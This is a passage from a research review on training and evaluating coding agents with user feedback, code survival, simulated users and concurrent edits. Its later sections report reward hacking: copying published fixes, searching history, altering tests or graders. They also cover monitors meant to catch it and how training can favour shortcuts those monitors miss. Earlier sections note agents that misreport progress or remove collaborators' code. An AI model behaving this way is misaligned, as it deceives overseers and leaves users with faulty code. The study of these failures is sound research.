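To learn from the other segments, they defined 24 features that a reader can judge from the conversation alone. Thirteen describe the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo work. Two record infrastructure faults. OpenAI's o3 model labelled the features without seeing the outcomes.

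The researchers then trained a critic, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a segment and estimates its chance of success. It practised recognising faulty work by predicting the features of every segment, and learned what counted as success by predicting the outcome of the few segments that had one. In the best version, a segment counted as a success only if every line survived. The training data also included 4,238 benchmark sessions with test results.

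The next table shows how well different critics predicted real outcomes. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a critic gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

| Critic trained on | AUC for merge | AUC for code survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark sessions only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Real outcomes and features | 0.58 | 0.69 |

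A critic trained only on test results did no better than guessing on real work, which is strong evidence that passing tests and producing code that developers keep are different skills. Even the best critic was only moderately accurate. Given a success and a failure, it would rank the failure higher about three times in ten.

Wang and colleagues argue that survival is the better training target because its AUC is 0.69, against 0.58 for the other proxy. Without the features, the two proxies score almost the same, at 0.65 and 0.64, so the advantage depends on how they combined each proxy with the features. It also depends on the threshold they chose for success. The AUC for survival dropped to 0.54 when they counted a segment as a success if at least half its lines survived.

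Some complaints predicted outcomes much better than others. In the real sessions, requests to undo work were associated with a success rate 13 percentage points lower, and misunderstood requests with one 5 points lower. User frustration made no measurable difference, and neither did incomplete work, although it lowered success on benchmarks by 21 points. Unrequested features and risky actions without permission were associated with slightly higher success, by 4 and 5 points respectively, possibly because they occur more often in ambitious sessions that produce a lot of code. Whatever the reason, an agent trained to maximise such an outcome might learn to do more than the user asked.

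### Using the critic

The critic can be used to choose among several fresh attempts at a task. Wang and colleagues collected eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic's first choice was correct 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained without the features and 57.9% for a random choice. Over all 500 tasks, the best critic's gain over random choice is smaller, about 4.7 points, because the choice makes no difference when all eight attempts succeed or all fail.

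The features also made the critic less dependent on which model it was judging. When choosing among four attempts by a single model, the critic without features beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but fell 8.1 points below it on Opus's. With features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 points on Opus's. This matters for any score learned from old logs, because the next agent may write code and explanations in a different style.

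For early stopping, the agent makes one attempt at a time and the critic accepts the first one it scores above 0.5. On the same 148 tasks, this took 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than the maximum of eight, and beat random choice by 17.7 points. Better judgment may not explain all of that gain, because the critic trained only on benchmark sessions gained 12.9 points under the same rule, even though its rankings of eight attempts were worse than random.

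The researchers also used the critic to select training data. They fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on equal-sized sets of real segments and tested the copies on SWE-bench Verified.

| Segments used for fine-tuning | Tasks solved out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 233 |
| Chosen at random | 231 |
| Chosen by the critic | 239 |
| All code survived | 252 |

Training the model to imitate randomly chosen real sessions did not improve it. When the critic chose the sessions, the trained model solved six more tasks than the starting model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When sessions were chosen by what had happened to the code, it solved 19 more.

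Two differences in method may reconcile that last result with the Qwen Team's finding that discarding rejected responses did harm. Wang and colleagues compared sets of equal size, while the Qwen Team removed data by setting the negative weight to zero. Wang and colleagues also selected by what happened to the code, while the Qwen Team selected by what the user wrote, and a developer may complain about a response and still keep most of it. Filtering can therefore help when good outcomes are plentiful and the signal is accurate, but it can do harm when it removes good work along with the bad.

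### Silent users and abandoned sessions

The share of replies that count as negative varies widely between studies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found negative sentiment in about 7% of roughly 36,000 turns by 372 developers at Google. The Qwen Team reported 20%. Baumann and colleagues counted corrections, failure reports and interruptions in 50% of turns in the SWE-chat sessions.

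The studies differed in their definitions as well as in their users and agents. Nam and colleagues found that their model often misclassified pasted error messages as anger, so they removed the error text and judged only what the developer had written. The Qwen Team's judge counts a pasted error message as a rejection. Both choices are sensible, since Nam and colleagues measure developers' feelings and the Qwen Team looks for faulty code, but a model trained on the labels will reflect whichever choice was made.

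Explicit ratings are much rarer. The Google developers could give every response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and did so on about 0.6% of turns. Sentiment analysis found a signal in about 8% of turns. It doesn't work on conversations that end after one request, which made up about a third of the total.

When training treats users' silence as approval, the model also learns from faulty responses that users didn't reject. With the Qwen Team's proportions, 1,000 responses would include 200 negative, 35 positive and 765 neutral ones. If every rejection is justified and users reject only half of all faulty responses, another 200 faulty responses are among the neutral ones, or 26% of them. Span-KTO trains the model to imitate all the neutral responses at full weight. The true share of faulty responses that users let pass is unknown and can't be determined from the logs alone.

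Developers also reject work without saying so. Baumann and colleagues calculate that people left 29.8% of agent-written code out of their commits. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents, but could count only those a developer mentioned. If someone discarded the output or repaired it in an editor, the conversation contained no sign of it. Measuring code survival captures some of these decisions, which is its main advantage over reading replies.

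Even after a user complains, the log rarely shows whether the problem was resolved. Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in only 9.33% of the breakdowns. The Qwen Team similarly obtained 9,253 pairs in which a user rejected one response and accepted its correction, about one for every nine rejections. Those pairs are the most informative examples in the dataset because each shows a wrong and a right answer to the same problem.

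Abandonment is even harder to detect. The Qwen Team's judge marked 1.0% of sessions as abandoned, for example when a user wrote that they would do the work themselves. A user who closes the window leaves no such message, so the session may look like a partial success. As with SWE-chat, some abandoned sessions may never reach the dataset.

Unhappy users may also stop producing data. At Google, developers who did not use the assistant in the second four weeks of the comparison had tended to write more negative messages in the first four. The correlation was weak (0.15), and many other things could explain it. But if dissatisfied users leave, later logs over-represent the people the agent already suits.

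### Wrong verdicts and late faults

An unfair complaint can teach a model to avoid something it did correctly. In one example from the Qwen Team's instructions, a user blames the assistant for failing to read a file that another program had locked. The judge flagged only about 0.8% of negative labels as unfair. That figure is probably too low, because a judge without access to the full tool output or the user's machine will miss many unfair complaints.

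The judge can also report complaints that users never made. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract breakdowns from their sessions, they told it to support each one with quotations and to miss a case rather than invent one. A second pass by the same model still rejected almost half, keeping 16,118 of 29,896. The first pass had often flagged behaviour that the model judged to be bad but the developer had not objected to. Human reviewers then confirmed 93% of a sample of the remaining cases. The Qwen Team warns its judge against the same mistake, but these results suggest that a warning isn't enough and that a second check is worth running.

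Mistaken approval may do more harm than an unfair complaint, because nobody comes back to correct it. In the date-parsing session, the developer's thanks would earn the office-setting response a positive label, and the judge would have no reason to call those thanks unfair. The code would also get a full survival score, because Wang and colleagues measure survival at the merge, long before the import fault comes to light. Both studies would record the session as a success and train a model to repeat the response.

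Security flaws are a common fault that users don't notice at once. Baumann and colleagues ran a vulnerability scanner on commits in SWE-chat. Where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, the commits introduced about 3.8 times as many vulnerabilities per line as human-written code. Yet developers kept 65.0% of what the agent wrote in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. The agent may have understood those requests better, or the developers may have checked less. In either case, a high survival rate is weak evidence that the code is safe.

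### Whose reactions, and to which agent?

The users in these datasets are unrepresentative of developers in general. The Qwen Team's users were senior engineers at one company. SWE-chat's sessions come from volunteers who chose to record them in public repositories, and about 69% of its data comes from one agent, Claude Code. The 13.3-point gain on Aone-bench may partly reflect who gave the feedback. If that internal benchmark resembles the engineers' own work, their feedback would help most there. The gain would still be valuable to the company, but it would be weaker evidence that such feedback helps elsewhere.

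Users who send more messages also have more influence within a dataset. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones. A frustrating session therefore produces several labelled responses, while there may be none from a request that the agent handled perfectly the first time.

Users in recorded sessions are also reacting to the agent they had at the time. Over the 20 months that Tang and colleagues studied, the rate of breakdowns fell, but cases where the agent broke instructions or reported its progress inaccurately made up a growing share of those that remained. In an archive from the start of that period, much of the training signal would concern faults that later agents had largely stopped making, and proportionally fewer examples would show the ones they still made.

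A user's recorded reply may not fit a new agent's work, because the new agent may never make the edit that prompted it. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from 109 recorded tasks, has a model play the user and give the recorded feedback only when the new agent does something that calls for it. People may also want different things from different agents. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 developers replayed parts of their own sessions, using other agents and a simulated version of themselves. Half noticed differences in how the agents worked with the user that could affect which agent they preferred. One developer preferred an agent that listened to one that kept proposing its own ideas.

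### From mining logs to learning online

Neither study tested its trained agents on users. Span-KTO uses users' objections for training, but its scores come from prepared tasks in which nobody objects, clarifies or changes their mind. The gains show that user feedback can improve an agent's ability to repair code, but not whether the engineers who supplied the feedback would reject fewer of the new agent's responses, which is the more direct measure of success.

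The Qwen Team also ran no matched comparison with online learning, so its results don't show how much learning from old conversations limited the model's improvement. A fair test would train two copies of the same model with the same loss and the same number of labelled replies. One copy would learn from an archive, and the other from successive batches of reactions to its own latest version. If both improved equally, the archive would be the better choice, because it is cheaper and doesn't expose anyone to an unfinished agent.

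*The Verification Horizon* describes current uses of user feedback in coding agents as "still largely passive and offline", meaning that developers extract signals from old logs and use them in the next round of training. The paper itself recommends moving to online learning, because users respond to what the agent actually did in real work and an agent could adapt as needs, environments and failures change. It also calls user feedback on-policy. The engineers' recorded replies were on-policy for the assistant they were using at the time, but a newly trained model has on-policy feedback only once users have reacted to that model.

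## What do recordings miss about how people and repositories respond?

A user's recorded reply responds to what a particular agent did. If a new agent does something else, the reply may make no sense, and the log doesn't contain the reply the user would have written instead. Recorded test results have the same limitation, and so do edits other people made to the repository while the original agent worked.

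### Changing one turn

At turn 11 of the date-parsing session, the agent wrote a test that reproduced the bug, and at turn 12 it edited the parser. Suppose a new agent does the same through turn 11 but at turn 12 edits nothing and asks, "Could a time-zone conversion be moving these invoices to another month?"

| Recorded material | Status after the new question |
|---|---|
| Turns 1 to 11, including the new test that fails | Still valid, because it all happened before the change |
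| Turn 13: the new test passes and two American tests fail | Wrong, because the unchanged parser still fails the new test and passes the American ones |
| The developer objects to the extra parameter | Refers to an edit that nobody has made |
| Turn 29: all tests pass | Wrong, because the bug is still there |
| "Thanks, merging" | There is nothing to merge |
| The import fault a month later | May never happen |

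The log contains no answer to the agent's question. The developer might reply that the spreadsheets contain no times, so the agent would return to the parser. Or the question might remind the developer of the nightly import, and the agent could then test that job and avoid the later fault.

Sending the next recorded message anyway could make the new agent look worse or better than it is. The agent might waste several turns looking for a parameter it never added. But it would also learn about the office setting before proposing a design, whereas the original agent learned about it only after choosing the wrong one.

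Some of the developer's message still applies. If another team's service uses the same function, the developer will probably object to any agent that changes its parameters. A replay needs to keep that preference but include it only when it is relevant. But preferences can also change during a session. *Hands-on Experience with Devin*, a researcher's account of using a coding agent, quotes a user of another AI tool: "My thoughts evolve as the agent is working."

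### Simulating the user from a recording

*SWE-WhatIf* handles this by using language models to turn a recorded session into a list of what the user wanted. Each item has criteria for accepting the work and, where needed, conditions for when the simulated developer should raise the request. For the date-parsing session, one criterion would be that the function's parameters stay the same, and the simulated developer would object only if the agent changed them. After every agent turn, a model checks the criteria and conditions, and the simulator writes the next reply in the user's style.

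The researchers compared this simulator with three others on 89 real sessions. An AI judge rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one, from 0 to 100. SWE-WhatIf averaged 53.2, and the simulator from *SWE-Together*, which follows a list of recorded messages and conditions for sending them, averaged 51.3. When the simulators had to write three replies in a row, their averages fell to 44.9 and 40.4.

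No recording shows how the user would have answered a different agent, so the researchers tested the simulated users' answers indirectly. They told one agent to avoid the actions that the real user had objected to and another to repeat them. If the simulated user is realistic, the first agent should do better on a score that combines task success with the number of messages the user has to send. With SWE-WhatIf as the simulator, the first agent did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23. With the other three simulators, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

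Each simulator also made typical errors. SWE-Together's simulator accepted whatever the agent had done, or just told it to continue, at least once in 96.1% of replays, mostly because no recorded message fitted. In 52.2% of replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested, and in 33.1% it made a request too early. An agent's score in such a conversation therefore depends partly on who or what plays the user.

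### Turning static problems into conversations

In a static evaluation, the model gets a complete task at the start and nobody intervenes. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) examines how scores change when a model has to get part of the task from a user. It uses 545 programming problems: 400 from APPS, 70 from LiveCodeBench and 75 from ClassEval.

For the interactive version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet shortened the problem descriptions and left out important details. For example, a problem about how long an airline passenger waits for lunch might omit the order in which attendants serve the seats. The same model then played the user, with access to the full problem and a correct solution. Each of 10 coding models had up to five attempts. Before each revision, the coding model was given its previous program and the user's latest comment, but not the rest of the conversation.

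The simulated user gave feedback as a sentence, a paragraph, a rewritten question or suggested changes to the code. The table shows the average share of tests that the models' programs passed.

| Setting | APPS (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) | ClassEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full problem, one attempt | 33.5 | 69.9 | 71.4 |
| Shortened problem, self-criticism, no user | 3.4 | 27.4 | 48.3 |
| Sentence | 27.1 | 61.1 | 64.2 |
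| Paragraph | 38.1 | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Rewritten question | 28.9 | 18.3 | 69.3 |
| Suggested code | 42.8 | 63.1 | 75.9 |

Feedback usually recovered most of the performance the models had lost, and suggested code sometimes raised their scores above the static ones. But the interactive models had more attempts and help from a user who could see the answer, so these results don't mean that conversation is easier to work from than a complete description.

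To compare rankings, Pan and colleagues added up how many places the models moved and divided by the largest possible total. For ten models, this is

$$\tilde F = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\lvert \sigma_{\text{static}}(i)-\sigma_{\text{interactive}}(i)\rvert,$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is model $i$'s rank. Identical rankings give 0. With suggested code, the three datasets gave values from 0.222 to 0.346, which corresponds to an average move of between one and two places. The best models generally stayed near the top. Some models moved four places on LiveCodeBench, but with only 70 problems there, chance may explain part of the movement.

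Feedback written as a paragraph changed the outcome of 21.8% of tests on average, and feedback given as suggested code changed 19.3%. Paragraphs also led the models to rewrite more of the program text. Weaker models often rewrote a lot of code without changing what it did, while stronger ones could change a program's behaviour with small edits.

Many programs improved even after the simulated user had wrongly judged whether the previous version worked. When the feedback included suggested code, some stronger models were more likely to make a program worse when that judgement was correct than when it was wrong. One possible reason is that the simulated user can judge a program correctly but still suggest a bad fix. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their simulated user as a substitute for real users.

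Later work has extended interactive evaluation to whole repositories. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user reveals requirements over several turns. When *SWE-WhatIf* ranked five models on 58 replayed tasks, the best model depended on how users specified and developed their requests. After reading simulated replays of their own sessions, 14 of 16 developers changed their ranking of three agents, and 10 changed their first choice.

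### When someone else edits the code

Users make edits as well as sending messages. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of the SWE-chat sessions, then tested what happens when a user's edit conflicts with the task.

They started with 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To find the code that mattered, they ran three models on each task and looked for lines that the models had all edited or read. An agent based on GPT 5.5 then wrote a small change near those lines, averaging seven lines, that looked plausible but was wrong. Let $R$ be the original repository, $e$ the wrong edit, $p$ a known correct repair and $V$ the test result, with 1 for a pass. The intended conditions were

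$$V(R+e)=0, \qquad V(R+p)=1, \qquad V(R+e+p)=0.$$

So the edit doesn't solve the task, and the correct repair no longer works when applied after it. The researchers confirmed all three conditions for 150 tasks. In another 42 tasks, the known repair no longer fit the edited file, and in the remaining 8, the agent received only a message.

During a session, the program tried up to three times to apply the edit when the agent read or changed the relevant lines. Each time, GPT-4o wrote a message as a developer who was sure the edit was right and wanted the agent to keep it. The next table shows the average results of three runs. The last column covers tasks that a model solved in most of its runs without user edits.

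| Model | Solved alone (%) | Solved with wrong user edits (%) | Previously solved tasks still solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 96.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 95.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 78.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7 | 66.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2 | 70.3 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8 | 63.8 | 81.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7 | 68.3 | 83.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3 | 64.3 | 87.2 |
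| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2 | 40.7 | 60.8 |

The average fell by 7.7 points, and MiniMax M2.7 dropped from third place to eighth. Some changes in outcome were probably due to chance. GPT 5.5 failed eight tasks it had previously solved but solved seven it had previously failed, so the edits had no clear effect on it. Across all nine models, new failures outnumbered new successes by about three to one.

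Further tests on some of the models showed that the conflicting code caused most of the drop in scores. Messages without edits changed four models' scores by between −2.0 and +3.0 points, while edits without messages lowered them by 1.0 to 9.5 points. When the user made a helpful edit instead, the average score of seven models barely changed.

Tan and colleagues used GPT 5.5 to classify 526 runs in which a model failed a task it had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the wrong behaviour introduced by the user was still active in the final code. In one Django task, a function saved a record to the wrong database, and the user added a check that skipped every database except the default. GLM 5.1 fixed the save command but made no other edit, and the task remained unsolved.

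Agents that rejected the user's edit could fail too. In another task, Claude Opus 4.8 treated the messages as an attack that had planted false instructions in its tool output. It ignored them and wrote the correct fix, but never removed the user's code. The final file contained three copies of that code, and the agent's own check passed because it counted the resulting behaviour as the intended behaviour.

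These results don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary work, because the simulated developer was always mistaken and grew more insistent when the agent resisted. An agent that kept the edit was following the user's request, even though the result failed the tests. A real developer might have reconsidered if the agent had explained the conflict.

### How an old reading leads to a wrong edit

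An agent can also damage a collaborator's work because it doesn't notice that a file has changed. The repository's state at turn $t$ depends on more than the agent's action $a_t$:

$$\mathcal{R}_t = F(\mathcal{R}_{t-1}, a_t, e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ stands for changes made by other people and programs. The agent's history includes its own edits, but it includes $e_t$ only if a tool or a person reports them.

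Suppose the agent reads the date parser at turn 5. At turn 8, the developer adds a function to the same file that looks up an office's date order. At turn 12, the agent rewrites the whole file from the turn 5 text, deleting the developer's function. The tests may still pass if none of them uses that function. An editing tool that replaces only a matching passage would give some protection, because it would report an error if the developer had changed that passage. If the developer's change was elsewhere in the file, the edit would succeed, but the agent would still be working from an outdated version of the code.

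Reading the code again doesn't always fix this, because search tools can also be out of date. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) compares three tools that supply code to agents while the repository is changing. Two of them mixed text from old and new versions in all 30 trials, though one did so before its index was manually updated. The third, which refreshed only to complete versions, never mixed them.

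In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how well agents cope with changes during a task. They ran an agent partway through a task, saved its history and workspace, and let it continue from there twice, once with nothing unexpected happening and once with a relevant change, such as to a collaborator's code, a tool's interface or the user's goal. They tested 17 agents on 120 scenarios, introducing the change at nine different points in each scenario.

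Every agent did worse after the changes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.35% of unchanged continuations but only 24.79% of changed ones. In the cases where it succeeded without the change, it succeeded with the change only 30.2% of the time. Chance alone can make two continuations end differently, but if the changes had been harmless, that figure should have been about 67% or higher.

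Part of the drop may come from stricter grading. The changed continuations had extra requirements, such as checking the current state again before editing or finishing. All 17 agents scored zero on scenarios with outdated evidence, but an agent could fail these without writing incorrect code. One agent regained access to current information, then edited the code without consulting it again. The original tests passed, but the agent failed the scenario for this and for editing outside the permitted area.

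Agents often handled direct edits by users much better. Kimi K3 succeeded both with and without the change in 63.5% of those scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60.8%. Even so, agents could damage other people's work and still pass the tests. In a Django task, a collaborator added a programming interface, which the agent used at first and then removed while fixing the original issue. All 39 original tests still passed.

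For five agents, Huang and colleagues also tried announcing the change, providing the current state, and removing the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps added 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points to the share of scenarios in which the agents succeeded both ways. Removing the old conversation was the most helpful step for four of the five agents, which supports the idea that outdated text misleads them. That share stayed below 18%, though, and raising the token budget beyond a certain point brought little improvement.

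### Passing tests and getting merged

A test suite also can't show whether maintainers would accept an agent's work. The most direct comparison comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-agent pull requests, which five models had produced for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written each one.

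Maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR used that figure as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score would be 34/68, or 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of attempts that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed.

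The maintainers objected to poor code quality, damage elsewhere in the project, and changes that didn't properly fix the issue. As Anthropic's models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more of the remaining objections were about code quality alone, and then those became less common too.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The baseline comes from 47 human changes and has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's standard error does not include. With a baseline of 55% or 81% instead of 68%, the same 34% merge rate would be adjusted to 62% or 42%. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a small check, METR found a wrongly rejected change in only 1 of 27 issues, but OpenAI found faulty tests in most of the difficult tasks it audited. If the tests rejected many good changes, the true gap would be smaller.

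The review also differed from real collaboration. Agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which METR gives as a reason not to treat the results as a fundamental limit on agents' abilities. Reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed tests and asked them to ignore missing new tests. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current agents may do better.

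Real sessions include the missing exchange between developer and agent, but they make it harder to compare agents. In the SWE-chat data from Baumann and colleagues, only one agent answered each prompt. If users reject one agent's work more often, that agent may be worse, or it may have received harder requests.

### Is training on static data to blame?

These studies provide good evidence that static tests miss important failures, but much less evidence that training on static data causes them. Tan and colleagues suggest that some open models' performance dropped so much in SWE-Touch because their developers had concentrated on static benchmarks. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size, training data and methods, and the researchers didn't train any of them differently to test the idea.

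An agent that practises in a sandbox where nobody else edits the repository won't learn to deal with a collaborator's changes, even though it is learning from its own actions. Recorded sessions could teach some of this if they included such changes and showed a good response. The main problem may therefore not be that the data comes from another agent.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) provides indirect evidence that agents depend on familiar code. The study rewrote repositories without changing what the programs did, and agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The agents also took more actions on the rewritten versions, and more than 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the repository and finding the relevant code. Training on the original repositories may have made the agents rely on familiar cues, but the rewritten versions may have been harder to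 navigate. Comparing agents that had and hadn't trained on the originals would help separate these explanations.

The Cobalt experiment with false test results comes closer to showing cause and effect, because it compared the same model before and after training. Ordinary training made the model more likely to abandon correct programs, and adding recorded histories with false feedback to the training data reversed the effect. In that case, what the recordings contained mattered more than whether they were fresh. SWE-Touch and SWE-Shift provide no comparable evidence about concurrent changes to a repository, since both tested models without retraining them.

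## Which failures appear only as the agent changes or gets real access?

A log records the habits of the agent that produced it, and training changes those habits. A shortcut that the old agent seldom took can become common once it earns reward. An agent with working credentials and days to act can also cause harm that does not occur in any sandboxed session.

### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

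Because tests check only the final code, an agent that copies the published fix gets the same reward as one that works out the repair. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team examined how often its Qwen-Turbo model behaved suspiciously on its training tasks. To block some obvious routes to the answer, the researchers had already deleted later commits from the repositories' histories and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

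| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Attempts that passed the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving solution material | 4.32 | 72.34 |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| All attempts | 100 | 59.99 |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78 | 56.39 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
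| Changing tests or expected results | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Changing the test set-up | 8.25 | 41.47 |

Only the two behaviours that involve searching for the answer had above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team calls these behaviours policy-dependent because they come from how the agent chooses to gather information. Developers can clean up a sandbox before training starts, but a later version of the agent may look somewhere they didn't think of.

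The pass rates don't prove that retrieval helped. Fixes may be easier to find for well-documented projects, whose bugs may also be easier to repair. Agents may also change tests mostly when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rate for attempts that change tests even if doing so sometimes works. Comparing attempts at the same task would give a clearer answer.

Sessions with retrieval made up only about 5% of all passes at this point, but training could raise that share considerably. Suppose developers repeatedly train the agent to imitate its own passing sessions, and each new version reproduces the mix of behaviour in those sessions exactly. If $x_k$ is the share of attempts that use retrieval in round $k$, then

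$$\frac{x_{k+1}}{1-x_{k+1}} = \frac{x_k}{1-x_k}\cdot\frac{p_s}{p_o},$$

where $p_s$ is the pass rate with retrieval, 72.34%, and $p_o$ is the pass rate without it, which works out at 59.43%. Starting from 4.32%, the share reaches 24% after ten rounds and 70% after twenty. An archive from the first round would still show 4.32%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that both pass rates stay fixed.

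Other shortcuts may be missing from the archive. If an agent uses a particular trick once in 100,000 attempts, an archive of 10,000 sessions has a 90% chance of containing no example. Reinforcement learning involves far more attempts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's account of training its latest models, describes batches of about 25,000 attempts. Ten such batches would have a 92% chance of including the trick, and training could then reinforce it.

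GRPO's credit assignment can make this reinforcement strong, especially on tasks that the agent can't otherwise solve. Xiaomi's researchers ran 16 attempts at each task, and the basic credit for an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. A shortcut that produces the only pass therefore gets $1 - 1/16$, or about 0.94, but it gets zero if all the other attempts pass honestly.

Controlled experiments also show reward hacking emerging during training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers told four models about three possible hacks, then trained them on coding tasks with reinforcement learning. All four began to hack the reward. Instructions that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. In another experiment, the models learned about the hacks from synthetic documents before reinforcement learning, and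 hacking again emerged in all four, even though their instructions didn't mention it.

The researchers gave the models knowledge of the hacks, so these experiments don't show how often a model would discover one by itself. Models do discover hacks in practice, though, and Cursor's developers found reward hacks even in live training.

### A monitor that keeps up with the agent

To discourage shortcuts, the Qwen Team added a monitor that examines the whole trajectory, including the agent's commands, network connections, file edits and final patch. The monitor compares these with a list of suspicious patterns, each of which specifies what evidence to look for, how the behaviour could leak the answer and how to respond. When a trajectory matches a high-risk pattern, a penalty reduces the reward for that behaviour.

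A list of shortcuts compiled before training would cover only those the researchers already knew about. After each stretch of training, they therefore sampled new trajectories from the current policy, giving priority to those that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent looked for new strategies in these trajectories, and the researchers added the recurring ones to the list before the next round. Prioritising passing trajectories makes sense because training will reinforce the behaviour in them.

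Xiaomi's researchers followed a similar routine. Before training, they had an agent search the sandboxes for leaked answers and other weaknesses, fixed what it found, and repeated this until it found nothing more. They still audited trajectories throughout training, because the changing policy might find a weakness the search had missed. When a grading model confirmed a hack, they set the attempt's reward to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both models they trained, but that figure excludes any hacks nobody recognised.

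Both teams reviewed sessions offline, after they had ended, but the reviews stayed useful because the sessions came from the latest version of the agent. Older examples helped too. Xiaomi's researchers collected cases of hacking from early experiments, had the model correct the faulty step and continue properly, and used the corrected versions in an earlier stage of training. They found that this improved the model's behaviour. Developers can use recordings to train an agent to avoid a failure, as long as they have noticed it.

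### What "clean" leaves out

The Qwen Team compared reinforcement learning with and without the monitor on three sets of SWE-bench tasks. An attempt that passes the tests is a shortcut pass if it triggers the monitor and a clean pass if it doesn't. The last two columns give the total of clean and shortcut passes.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, no monitor (%) | Clean passes, monitor (%) | Shortcut passes, no monitor (%) | Shortcut passes, monitor (%) | All passes, no monitor (%) | All passes, monitor (%) |
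|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 | 77.84 | 65.68 |
| Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 | 74.49 | 67.17 |
| Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 | 54.04 | 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 | 68.79 | 61.09 |

On average, monitoring cut shortcut passes from 28.57% to 0.56% and raised clean passes from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell on all three benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the agent that cheated more. During the unmonitored run, the total pass rate could stay high even while clean passes dropped sharply late in training.

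Some of the gain of about 20 points in clean passes may come from the monitored agent using skills that both agents had, rather than from getting better at repairing code. The unmonitored agent may have looked up some fixes that it could have written unaided, and each of those counts against its clean score.

The same monitor shaped the training and determined which passes counted as clean, so any shortcut it missed counts as a success. About a third of the monitored agent's clean passes would have to involve hidden shortcuts to erase its whole advantage, assuming the unmonitored agent's clean passes had none. That is a large share, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement.

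Training can also favour shortcuts that a monitor misses. If two shortcuts pass the tests equally often and the monitor detects only one, the other earns more reward. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detecting reward hacking, describes this as a feedback loop in which optimisation changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. A reviewer that played no part in training would provide a better check. Developers could also block access to published solutions during the final test, as the Qwen Team did in another experiment by disabling network access.

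An agent's code can get worse even when it passes the tests without cheating. Xiaomi's researchers found that some agents, under pressure to pass more tests, increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors or weakened input checks. An agent trained with a grader that also compared the quality of passing solutions tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the task. A monitor that checks only for leaked answers would not detect this difference in quality.

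### What real access adds

Suppose the date-parsing agent gets permission to run the nightly import instead of working only on a copy of the code. It now needs credentials for the invoice database and network access to it. If the import also emails customers, a test run could send hundreds of wrong invoices that can't be recalled. Other teams may use the same database, and developers may edit the code while the import is running.

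A log from a more restricted agent might end at the first permission error, when the agent asks the developer for help. It wouldn't show what a more persistent agent would do after the same error. A sandbox with a fake database also wouldn't show how a mistake affects other people's work.

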